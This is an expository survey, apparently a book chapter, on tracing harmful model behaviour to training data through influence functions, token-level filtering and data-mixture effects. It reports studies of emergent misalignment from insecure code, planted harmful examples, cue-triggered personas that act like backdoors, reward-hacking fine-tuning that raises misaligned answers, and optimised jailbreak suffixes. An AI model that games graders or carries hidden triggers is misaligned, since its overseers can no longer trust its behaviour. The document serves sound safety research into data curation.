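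WildGuard labels all the bad advice as unsafe, so its ranking in the table depends on finer differences in the probabilities it assigns. To test it more fairly, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. They used the AUC to measure how well each method separated the two. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998, so it put about one pair in 5,000 in the wrong order. EK-FAC's was 0.9171, or about one pair in 12.

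Yet WildGuard was no better at choosing what to remove. When the researchers deleted the top-ranked fifth of the mixture, WildGuard's choices included more bad advice, but deleting EK-FAC's choices led to slightly less misalignment. Half of the mixture was bad, so a method that could remove only a fifth had to choose among bad examples, and detecting bad advice almost perfectly doesn't help with that choice. If the researchers had deleted half of the data, WildGuard would probably have been the better tool.

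Whether a document's content is harmful depends on its text, but its causal contribution, the difference it makes to a model trained on it, also depends on the model and the other data. Researchers often use content as a stand-in for contribution when they evaluate attribution methods. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a small set of harmful examples in a benign dataset and counted how many of them each method ranked near the top. For Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of the top 100 examples chosen by their own method were harmful, compared with 5.6% for influence functions. The planted set clearly mattered as a group, since adding it raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.53% to 100%. But this kind of test treats every planted example as equally responsible, and a good content classifier could pass it without measuring influence.

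Text can also contribute to harm without looking harmful. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues examined Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses from another dataset, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They tested the models with harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. These attacks succeeded 7 to 11 percentage points less often than against models trained on all of Tulu 3. Deleting instead the 20% that a language model judged least safe changed the success rate by two points or less.

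The judge worked better when it removed less text. For Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models, attacks succeeded 38% of the time with no filtering, 35% after removing the tenth of the text that the judge rated worst, and 43% after removing the worst two-fifths. Reddy and colleagues suggest that by then the judge had already removed the damaging text and had begun removing text that supported safety. The gradient filter lowered the rate to 30% when it removed one-fifth, but it too had lost its advantage at two-fifths. Its scores may partly reflect subject matter, because the examples it removed included a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography.

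These deletions give a rough idea of how much a document's source matters in a real dataset. The gradient filter removed 7.9% of one collection of maths problems and 54.2% of a group of hand-written responses, with every other subset in between. Removal is a yes-or-no outcome that applies to 20% of documents, so its total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Given the range of subset rates, the variance between subsets can be at most (0.542 − 0.2) × (0.2 − 0.079), or about 0.041. The source therefore accounts for at most 26% of the variation in what the filter removed. The true share is probably much lower, since most subsets had rates well inside that range.

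Harmful text can also help developers make a model safer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), making 10% of the pretraining data posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, raised one toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5. Prompting then lowered that model's score to 29.1, and weak steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, lowered it to 16.3. Both techniques worked better on this model than on one trained only on clean data. An audit of the model without prompting or steering would give the 4chan posts a positive score, but deleting them could leave developers with a more toxic model once they apply either technique.

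### Scoring documents against a concept

If the measure of behaviour, φ, is the probability of one harmful answer, documents that happen to share its vocabulary may score highly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace that probability with a measure of how strongly a concept is present inside the network. At a chosen layer, the network represents a text as a list of numbers, a(x). The researchers find a direction v in that space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and set

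φ = v · a(x)

Concept scores change only part of the standard influence formula. In one test, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The standard scores pointed to training text about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept scores pointed to text about criminality and conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets in which half of the examples were benign and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths mistakes. When they deleted examples and retrained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence controlled the trait better than standard influence functions on every dataset. The insecure-code dataset is a real counterpart to source B. A model trained on all of it had an "evil" score of about 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, so an auditor who trained on the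 source alone might well have approved it. Training on a small, high-scoring part of it raised the "evil" score to about 10. This increase is partly expected, because any method that favours insecure code over secure code will concentrate the harmful half.

In another experiment, selecting documents was clearly better than accepting or rejecting a whole source. OpenAssistant is a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, about 2–3% of which is toxic. Before training on the English portion, a model scored 38 on a test of following instructions and 0.5 for "evil". Training on all of that portion raised these scores to 67 and 2.3. Training on only 5% of it, chosen for safety, also raised the instruction score to 67, but the "evil" score rose only to 0.8.

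The method that chose this 5% scored each document by how strongly the original model's representation of it pointed in the "evil" direction, which is closer to a measure of content than of contribution. It was about 20 times faster than an influence function. So content can be a good enough guide when harmful documents resemble the harm developers want to prevent. But the same method sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil.

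### Insecure code and harmful answers

Models fine-tuned on insecure code can give malicious advice about subjects unrelated to programming, whereas models fine-tuned on secure code do not. To test how individual code examples are connected to this harm, Reddy and colleagues used two models that other researchers had misaligned with insecure code. They collected each model's harmful answers to non-coding questions, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by the average similarity between each example's gradient and those of the answers.

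The insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of pairs for the Mistral model, but in only 60.4% for the Qwen model. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so any connection was weak or absent until the models became misaligned.

If the scores in both datasets follow bell curves with the same spread, these percentages imply that about 38% of the variance in scores lies between the secure and insecure datasets for Mistral, and only about 3% for Qwen. An auditor using the Qwen scores to pick individual documents would delete a lot of secure code. But earlier retraining experiments had shown that the insecure dataset as a whole causes misalignment and the secure one does not. Qwen's low between-source share could mean that insecure examples differ greatly in their effects, or that gradient similarity measures those effects poorly in this model. Reddy and colleagues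 did not retrain on subsets of the code, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Deleting influential documents or rewriting them

Even accurate scores may not help much if deletion is the wrong intervention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples for their influence on this behaviour and selected the 1,600 at each end of the ranking. Across four models, deleting either set or doubling its weight had unstable effects. These effects were no more reliable than those from doing the same to random examples, and they sometimes went in the wrong direction.

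The researchers then kept the questions in the selected examples but replaced each response with a statement that the model could not answer the question. For a one-billion-parameter model, rewriting the 1,600 examples that most discouraged it from declining to answer raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35% to 49%. Rewriting random examples raised the share to only 39%. The influence scores had therefore identified examples that affected how often the model declined, although deleting them changed little.

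Paulo et al. and Reddy et al. got better results from deletion, but they removed a fifth of their data, while Luo et al. never removed more than 5%. Part of the explanation may be that the examples left in a large general dataset can often teach the same behaviour. An auditor who finds large differences between documents should therefore test the planned deletion against random removal before recommending it.

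### Reusing an audit on another model

To save computation, developers may want to reuse one model's scores for the next. On automotive advice, Paulo and colleagues found that scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, well below the agreement between seeds of a single model. On career and education advice, some correlations were negative.

The retraining results were more favourable. OLMo became less misaligned when the researchers deleted the examples that other models ranked highest than when they deleted those ranked lowest, but the gap was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Using a model from the same family did not clearly help. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model produced only about half the gap that the seven-billion-parameter model's own scores did.

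The finding that these datasets cause misalignment transferred across models much better than the rankings of documents within them. All 11 models that Paulo and colleagues tested became more misaligned after training on the bad advice, though to very different degrees. An auditor could reasonably warn the developers of another model about these datasets, but not tell them which fifth of the documents to delete.

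Other researchers have had more success in transferring document scores:

- Luo and colleagues found that two OLMo 2 models, one seven times the size of the other, shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 2.5%. Choosing examples to rewrite with the smaller model's scores generally worked better than choosing at random, even for models from other families.
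- The gradient filter for Tulu 3 used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and its selections made models from three families harder to attack, including one with eight billion parameters.
- In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), image classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller than the target predicted the effects of training data almost as well as classifiers of the target's size, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21. Neither figure is high, so little accuracy was lost partly because there was little to lose.

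The breadth of the data may explain some of the disagreement. Documents in general datasets differ in ways most models would detect, while ranking 5,900 similar pieces of bad career advice depends on finer distinctions.

But breadth can't explain everything. Reddy and colleagues also used each misaligned model's gradients to score the secure and insecure code against the other model's harmful answers. The insecure example still scored higher in 83.2% of pairs with Mistral's gradients and Qwen's answers, but in only 24.7% with Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers. An auditor who used the Qwen model to explain Mistral's behaviour would have ranked the secure example as more harmful in about three-quarters of pairs.

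## When is a whole document too coarse a unit?

Scoring a whole document can hide differences among its parts, just as scoring a whole source can hide differences among its documents. A long forum thread may be harmless except for one sentence that recommends a dangerous dose. An auditor who scores the whole thread gets a single number that aggregates the scores of its tokens.

A model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the separate tokens. Its loss on token t is L_t = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability that the model gives that token after reading the ones before it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the influence function splits in the same way:

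I(z) = Σ_t I_t(z), where I_t(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_t(z, θ)

If the training loss averages over tokens instead of adding them up, the document's score is the mean of its token scores.

Suppose document A has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 score 1 and the rest score 0, for a mean of 0.01. Document B also has 1,000 tokens, and each scores 0.02, so B ranks above A by mean score. That order is correct if the developers can delete only whole documents, because deleting B removes a total score of 20 and deleting A removes 10. If they can edit the text, A is the better target, because cutting 10 tokens from A removes as much of the score as cutting 500 from B.

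Estimation error makes the problem worse. Suppose that each of A's 990 irrelevant tokens gets a random score with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of exactly 0. The sum of these errors has a standard deviation of about 6, not far below the 10 points of real evidence. About 13% of equally long documents with no evidence would then rank above A. If the auditor instead averaged each document's ten highest token scores, A would get about 1 and the documents with no evidence about 0.5, so A would almost always rank first.

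### Deleting toxic documents or penalising toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tested whether deleting high-scoring documents makes a model less toxic. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on one billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to score every training document for its effect on the probability of a large set of toxic sentence endings. They deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of documents and retrained the model from scratch each time.

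Deleting up to a tenth of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 21% and reduced its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage by 13%. Some of that damage may come from training on half as much text.

According to Matlin and colleagues, these document scores mixed together common function words, isolated high-scoring tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Scoring tokens separates a toxic passage from the harmless text around it, but it doesn't solve the problem of function words, which help a model write any sentence.

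Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the measure of behaviour as well as the unit. Their method, IF-Guide, scores each token by its effect on toxic endings minus its effect on non-toxic ones, much as Paulo and colleagues contrasted more and less misaligned answers. It marks the highest-scoring 1% of tokens in the corpus. To guard against isolated high scores, it then ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. Working down this list, it selects each marked token and the tokens immediately before and after it until it has 2% of the corpus.

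The developers don't delete the selected tokens. They train the model to avoid them, using the loss

−Σ log p_t over the other tokens + λ Σ log p_t over the selected tokens

With λ = 1, training lowers the probability of a selected token by the same rule that raises the probability of other tokens. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. For comparison, it includes models trained on data in which clean text replaced whole documents removed by a toxicity classifier.

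| Model | Toxic, ordinary training | Toxic, documents filtered by classifier | Toxic, IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 | 23.0 |

The method greatly reduced toxicity in every model, but it also raised perplexity, by only 4% for the smallest model and by 29% for Llama. The increase for Llama was larger than the one caused by deleting half the documents for Pythia-160M. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the larger models had too little training data. When they applied the method during further training of finished models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and toxicity still fell severalfold.

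These results don't show how much of the improvement came from scoring tokens, because IF-Guide also used a different measure of behaviour and a different intervention from the failed deletions. A further experiment partly separates these changes by setting λ = 0, so that the model still reads the selected tokens as context but training neither rewards nor penalises it for predicting them. For Pythia-410M, this reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 57.5% to 26%, and adding the penalty reduced it to about 9%. Ignoring the tokens therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total reduction.

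Ignoring a token is much closer to deleting a document than penalising a token is, so this is reasonable evidence that the finer unit helped. It isn't conclusive, because the selection still used the improved measure of behaviour. A clean test would rank whole documents by the same measure, delete 2% of the corpus, and compare the result with ignoring 2% of tokens.

A single token may also be too fine a unit. When Coalson and colleagues penalised only the marked tokens for Pythia-410M, 43% of prompts still had a toxic continuation. Including one neighbour on each side reduced this to 9%, but including two on each side raised it to 45%. They suggest that the wider window took in too much harmless text. Since the 2% limit stayed the same, the wider window would also have left room for fewer high-scoring tokens.

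### Finding planted facts

There is no agreed list of the documents responsible for toxicity, so attribution methods can't be checked against one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CATT, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, that provides such a list for invented facts. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, each of which returns a fixed, invented value. Each fact appears in N differently worded documents of roughly 250 tokens, such as a tutorial or a test file. The fine-tuned model then completes a sentence about a function, and an attribution method ranks all the training documents by their influence on the answer. Recall is the share of the N relevant documents that appear in the top N.

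With 50 facts, a random ranking has a recall of 0.02. As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Factors other than tokens also contributed to this decline. Each document matters less when 49 others teach the same fact. The number of training steps also stayed about the same, so the model saw each document 200 times when N was 1 but only 4 times when N was 50. TRAK also lost information by compressing the gradients. The recall of a version that kept about 30 times as many dimensions fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

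Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every relevant document. A distractor is a single line that copies the wording of the test sentence and ends with the right answer, but names a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to about zero for every N, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. An ordinary keyword search still averaged 0.96, so the text contained enough information to identify the relevant documents.

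Token scores helped the researchers find two causes. One is the dilution in the example of documents A and B, where a few informative tokens disappear into an average over the whole document. The other comes from the loss itself. The ordinary loss and an alternative called the negative log-odds have gradients that point in the same direction but differ in length:

∇(−log p_t) = (1 − p_t) × ∇(−log[p_t/(1 − p_t)])

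The factor 1 − p_t is 0.5 when the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. A model that has learned a fact well assigns a high probability to the token that states it, so the ordinary loss shrinks the score of the token an auditor wants to find. Using the log-odds instead removes this factor.

The table gives the recall of gradient similarity for one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

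| Loss used for scoring | Average over all tokens | Average over the ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Either change alone misses most of the relevant documents, while the two together find all of them. But much of the benefit of selecting tokens in this test comes from correcting for length. The distractors are only about 12 tokens long, so averaging divides their scores by a much smaller number than it does for the real documents. Across all values of N, the same method with the log-odds loss had an average recall of 0.05 when it averaged the token scores, 0.85 when it added them and 0.99 when it used the ten highest. An auditor could have fixed most of the problem by adding the scores instead of averaging them.

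Length is only part of the explanation, however. With EK-FAC and the ordinary loss, average recall was 0.06 when documents were scored by the mean over their tokens, 0.44 by the sum and 0.87 by the ten highest-scoring tokens. The benefits were smaller in a second task, in which the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into two queues. Both changes together raised EK-FAC's average recall there from 0.19 to 0.55. The best number of tokens to keep was also larger than for the functions, which suggests that the evidence for a rule takes up more of the document.

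The documents that state a fact can differ from the ones a model depends on. To test how well different scores identify the examples a model depends on, Yu and colleagues used an existing collection of about 1.6 million training examples, each made from a single sentence. For 50 facts, they deleted the 11,522 highest-ranked examples and retrained a smaller model. Accuracy on those facts fell by 30 percentage points with EK-FAC's usual scores and by 44 with the log-odds loss. Also selecting the top ten tokens increased the drop only to 46 points. Deleting every example that annotators had marked as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by just 9 points.

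Changing the loss therefore mattered much more than selecting tokens when the researchers measured the effect of deletion. This is less surprising because each example was a single sentence, with little irrelevant text to dilute the evidence. Token selection should matter more for long documents in which a short passage causes the harm. It may help less when a harmful tone or attitude runs through the whole text. CATT doesn't test harmful behaviour of either kind.

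The log-odds scores also have a theoretical drawback. The models were trained to minimise the ordinary loss, so a log-odds score no longer estimates how the model would change if a document counted slightly more in training. The retraining results justify using the scores for ranking, but not adding them up to predict how much a harmful behaviour would decline.

### Filtering tokens by their content

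Developers can also remove tokens without computing any influence scores. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show such knowledge even without filtering. They trained one classifier to recognise medical tokens and another to recognise medical documents, then used each to filter a corpus of educational web text.

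The study filtered medical tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads a medical token as context but doesn't learn to predict it, as in the λ = 0 version of IF-Guide. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

To compare the units fairly, Rathi and Radford varied how strict each classifier was, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered corpus. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering. This is better evidence that the unit matters than the IF-Guide experiments, because the aim and the general kind of intervention stay the same. The classifiers weren't identical, though, since they were trained on different labels.

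With token removal, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/30 of the compute. Each classifier used the threshold that best balanced missed and wrongly flagged text, so the two filters may not have done equal damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

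The unit also affected how well developers could control the models afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse medical questions but answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The model trained with document filtering refused general questions nearly as often as medical ones.

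A developer can train a token classifier without labelling each token separately. Rathi and Radford did this by giving every token the label of its whole document or sentence. These classifiers were only slightly worse at recognising medical tokens than those trained on token-level labels, and the models trained on the text they filtered were only marginally worse. Coarse labels can work here because the classifier reads the tokens and can learn that "catheter" appears mainly in medical documents while "Tuesday" appears everywhere. An auditor who has only a score for each document, without its text, can't make that distinction.

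All these classifiers label tokens by subject, not by their influence on the model. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that such a filter could miss some highly influential tokens because they contain no obvious medical knowledge. But classifiers take little compute to run. Coalson and colleagues estimated that computing influence scores for one billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on a high-end graphics processor, although a smaller model and other shortcuts cut that to 7.5 hours. Matlin and colleagues point out that the IF-Guide experiments don't establish whether influence scores outperform a token classifier once compute is taken into account, or whether what the scores show about toxic text would apply to a new corpus.

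### What a token score leaves out

A token score is harder to interpret than a document score, even though it looks more precise, because a document's score can be divided among its tokens in more than one way. Coalson and colleagues divide it by prediction, so a token's score covers every parameter change that would help the model predict that token. Grosse and colleagues mainly divide it by position, so a token's score covers the changes that arise while the network processes that token, including changes that help it predict later ones. Both sets of token scores add up to the same document score, but they can highlight different words.

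When influence is scored by token position, the highlighted word may not be the one that matters. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the high score falls on "President", the position from which the model makes that prediction. Grosse and colleagues also warn that a network might gather information about a sentence at its punctuation marks, so a comma could score highly even though deleting it would change little. They found token scores useful for locating the influential part of a text, but learned little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative.

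Other definitions produce scores without a sign. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a training token by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under two updated versions of the model. These scores can show which phrases are most closely connected to an output, but not whether they make the output more or less likely.

For curation, scores for individual token predictions have the clearest meaning. Each score estimates the effect of training slightly less on predicting one token while keeping that token as context. This makes the scores a natural guide to loss masking, but masking removes the token's loss entirely, and an estimate based on a small reduction may not hold for complete removal.

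A token's score by prediction doesn't estimate the effect of deleting the token, because deletion also changes the context for everything that follows. Grosse and colleagues tried to capture this effect on context by replacing the token's numerical representation with zeros, but did not find this satisfactory. The difference can be serious in text that concerns an auditor. In "Do not take more than four tablets", the score by prediction for "not" reflects only what the model learns from predicting "not" after "Do", but deleting the word would turn a warning into dangerous advice. An auditor considering such an edit should score the whole edited document and compare its score with the original's.

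## Can a source be judged apart from the rest of the training data?

The same source can be harmful in one training mixture and harmless in another, because what a model learns from a document depends on the other documents in the training set. Similarly, what it learns from a word depends on the surrounding sentence. These are contextual effects, like those in elections where a group's support for a candidate varies with the group's share of voters in the precinct. For training data, the relevant context is often the whole training set.

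*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured such an effect in image-generating models. One dataset had 7.94 million images, of which a classifier had labelled 96,000 unsafe. Another had the same 96,000 unsafe images but only about 900,000 others. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, the model trained on the larger dataset produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, and the model trained on the smaller one 26.2%. With no unsafe images in training, the rate was 16.6% for a dataset of about the larger size and 15.3% for one of 769,000 images. The same unsafe images therefore added 4 points in the larger dataset and roughly 11 in the smaller one.

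The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. All these models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smaller dataset trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often. But this repetition probably doesn't explain the difference. When Friedrich and colleagues doubled the training time for a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images, the rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

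How much harm a source causes can also depend on the kind of text in the rest of the mixture. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was the right thing to do, such as preserving research data so that others could reproduce a result. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 12% and 31% of questions about private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users, up from at most 2.4% before fine-tuning. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the rate, but adding 50 examples of good advice about private data brought it back to about its original level.

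### Old bird names and current ones

Adding clean data usually weakens the effect of bad data or leaves it unchanged, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it strengthens it. In one harmless demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned models on two sets of requests to name a bird. In the first set, every request began with the user name Michael, which served as a cue, and the answers were bird names from an 1838 book that have since dropped out of use. The second set made the same requests under other user names, and the answers were names from the book that are still current. The researchers then asked the models general questions, such as how many states the US has, and used a judge model to assess whether each answer read as if it came from the 19th century.

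After training on 600 examples with archaic names, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, gave 19th-century answers to a user named Michael at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 current names to the training data raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, but it stayed at about 6% or less for other user names. An auditor who trained a model on the archaic names alone, or who tested the model trained on both sets without using the name Michael, would have seen little wrong with the archaic names.

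The rate at which Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to Michael rose and then fell as the share of archaic names in its training data grew. In training sets of 5,000 examples, the rate was between 39% and 61% when archaic names made up 2% to 15% of the data, and below 5% when they made up none of it or at least 60%.

Adding examples also lengthens training, which could have caused the increase. Clarke and colleagues checked this most directly in a similar experiment, in which a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers that contained no German words. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even after as many steps as the largest mixture. When 100,000 ordinary lists were added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the cue was present. In the bird-name experiment, Gemma's rate was only 7.7% after training on 100 archaic and 20,500 current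 names for as many steps as the largest mixture. Longer training alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect, although the researchers did not repeat these controls for every mixture.

The percentages for the bird names are less reliable because the judge was lenient. When people reviewed 220 Gemma answers that the judge had labelled as 19th-century, the main rater found a consistent persona in only 55.5% of them. A stricter rater, who reviewed a smaller sample, found a consistent persona in 27.5%. Multiplying Gemma's 77.3% by these rates would reduce it to about 43% or 21%, both still well above the rate for archaic names alone.

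Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a grading rule while defeating its purpose. Each example came with an instruction to do whatever passed the grader. After training on 970 of these, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time when the same instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were reward hacking and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate was 15.7% with the grader instruction and 4.5% with the ordinary one. All the runs had the same number of steps, so 194 reward-hacking examples in a mixture led to more misaligned answers under the grader instruction than 970 on their own.

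These are small models fine-tuned on purpose-built data, and no one has shown the effect in pretraining. It also did not appear with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made the model misaligned even without clean data. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples to that dataset had the usual diluting effect. When the advice carried no cue, the rate of misaligned answers fell from around 22% to around 5%.

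### Why clean data can strengthen an effect

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Suppose that the amount of 19th-century style in an answer is

y = β_task·u + β_cue·v + noise

where u is the strength of the task (a request for a bird name) and v is the strength of the cue (the name Michael). Fitting the regression means choosing the two coefficients that minimise the squared errors plus λ(β_task² + β_cue²). The penalty represents the tendency of a fine-tuned model to stay close to the original.

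In the archaic examples, the task and the cue always occur together. The data therefore determine only the sum of their contributions, and the penalty determines how that sum is divided. The task is a much stronger feature than the cue, which is a single name, so it can make the same contribution with a smaller coefficient and a smaller penalty. The regression therefore attributes nearly all of the style to the task. A general question contains the cue but not the task, so the answer shows almost none of the style.

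The current names break this tie because they contain the task without the cue and have modern answers. The task can no longer explain the archaic answers, so the regression assigns them to the cue. Since the cue can appear in any question, the archaic style now spreads to subjects unrelated to birds.

Let n_p be the number of examples with the cue and n_c the number without it. The share of the style that appears in answers to general questions with the cue is

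L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and c measure how heavily the penalty falls on the task and on the cue, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. The number q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the task, to 1, when they match it perfectly. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 cued examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 20,000 clean examples raises L to 0.73 if they match the task perfectly, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated. This is consistent with the experiment, in which adding general instruction data instead of current bird names had practically no effect.

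The formula also produces the rise and fall, because with a fixed total number of examples, L is small when either n_p or n_c is close to zero. But for perfectly matching data, the peak should come when half of the examples have the cue, and Gemma's highest rates came when 8% and 15% of them did. The formula puts the peak that low only if q is about 0.03 or less, which seems too small for requests that differ from the cued ones only in the user name.

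Measurements inside the network fit the explanation better. After training on the German model's number lists alone, the second copy shifted slightly towards German on all prompts, too little to affect its answers. After training on a mixture, it shifted much further when the cue was present and hardly at all otherwise. Clarke and colleagues still call the regression a simplified hypothesis, partly because it can't explain why enough cued examples sometimes work without clean data.

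### Toxic pretraining data and later training

A source's effect also depends on the training that comes after it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the 4chan study mentioned earlier, kept about 20 billion tokens of clean web text constant and varied the amount of 4chan data added, from 0% to 25% of the pretraining corpus. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model twice at each level, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of two sets of prompts.

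| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts | Effect of the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| Training on preferences between responses | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

After each of the five treatments, the model trained on the posts is less toxic than the one trained without them, but the differences of 1.7 and 3.1 points may be noise because there were only two runs per level.

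Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and it did more damage to the model trained with 4chan posts. But medium steering did slightly less damage to that model than strong steering did to the clean one, and it still brought toxicity down to 8.2, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, so the extra damage doesn't explain the lower toxicity. When the posts made up more than 10% of the corpus, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

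The researchers suggest that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so that steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. As evidence, simple classifiers were slightly better at recognising toxic text from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than from that of a model trained with none.

Deleting the posts could therefore backfire for developers who plan to steer the model, though it makes sense for those who release it untreated. The choice is harder for developers who steer the model but also publish its weights because, as Friedrich and colleagues point out, users can remove defences that operate only while a model runs. Without steering, the model would return to a toxicity of 49.5.

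Other research gives more support to filtering. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that detoxifying a corpus before training made models substantially less toxic but slightly reduced the quality of their text. As described earlier, Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. They suggest that such a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic text often uses familiar words. Filtering may therefore work better for removing knowledge than for changing tone.

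Developers can also change the mixture by adding data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's alignment more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones, but that filtering may still be useful for especially harmful examples.

Even testing after the first round of fine-tuning may be too early. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining six copies of a partly trained model, each on 500 million tokens from a different source. After identical fine-tuning, the six versions were within about a point of one another on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained them to give more helpful responses, using preferences between pairs of answers. Refusal rates fell by 32 points in the version trained on ordinary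 web text and by 24 points in the version trained on safety text. This safety text included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts, so a filter for harmful content might have removed much of it.

The order of the data also mattered. When the model was trained on the safety text after a second batch of web text, its refusal rate on one test later fell by 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 points when the order was reversed. A score that depends only on which documents are in the corpus would be the same for both models. The effect may be negligible in large training runs, though. It was 9 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion others, but only about half a point when they came after 4 trillion. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

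### Four training runs for two sources

Developers often test sources one at a time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each new source by training small models on half that source and half the data mixture from the previous large run. This shows how a source behaves alongside realistic data, but no test includes two new sources. If developers instead leave out one source at a time, no run shows how the model behaves with two sources removed.

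To detect an interaction between sources A and B, an auditor needs all four combinations. The runs should be equally long, with ordinary text in place of whatever is missing. Suppose that three of them give these rates of harmful answers:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | not yet known | 8% |
| With A | 8% | 12% |

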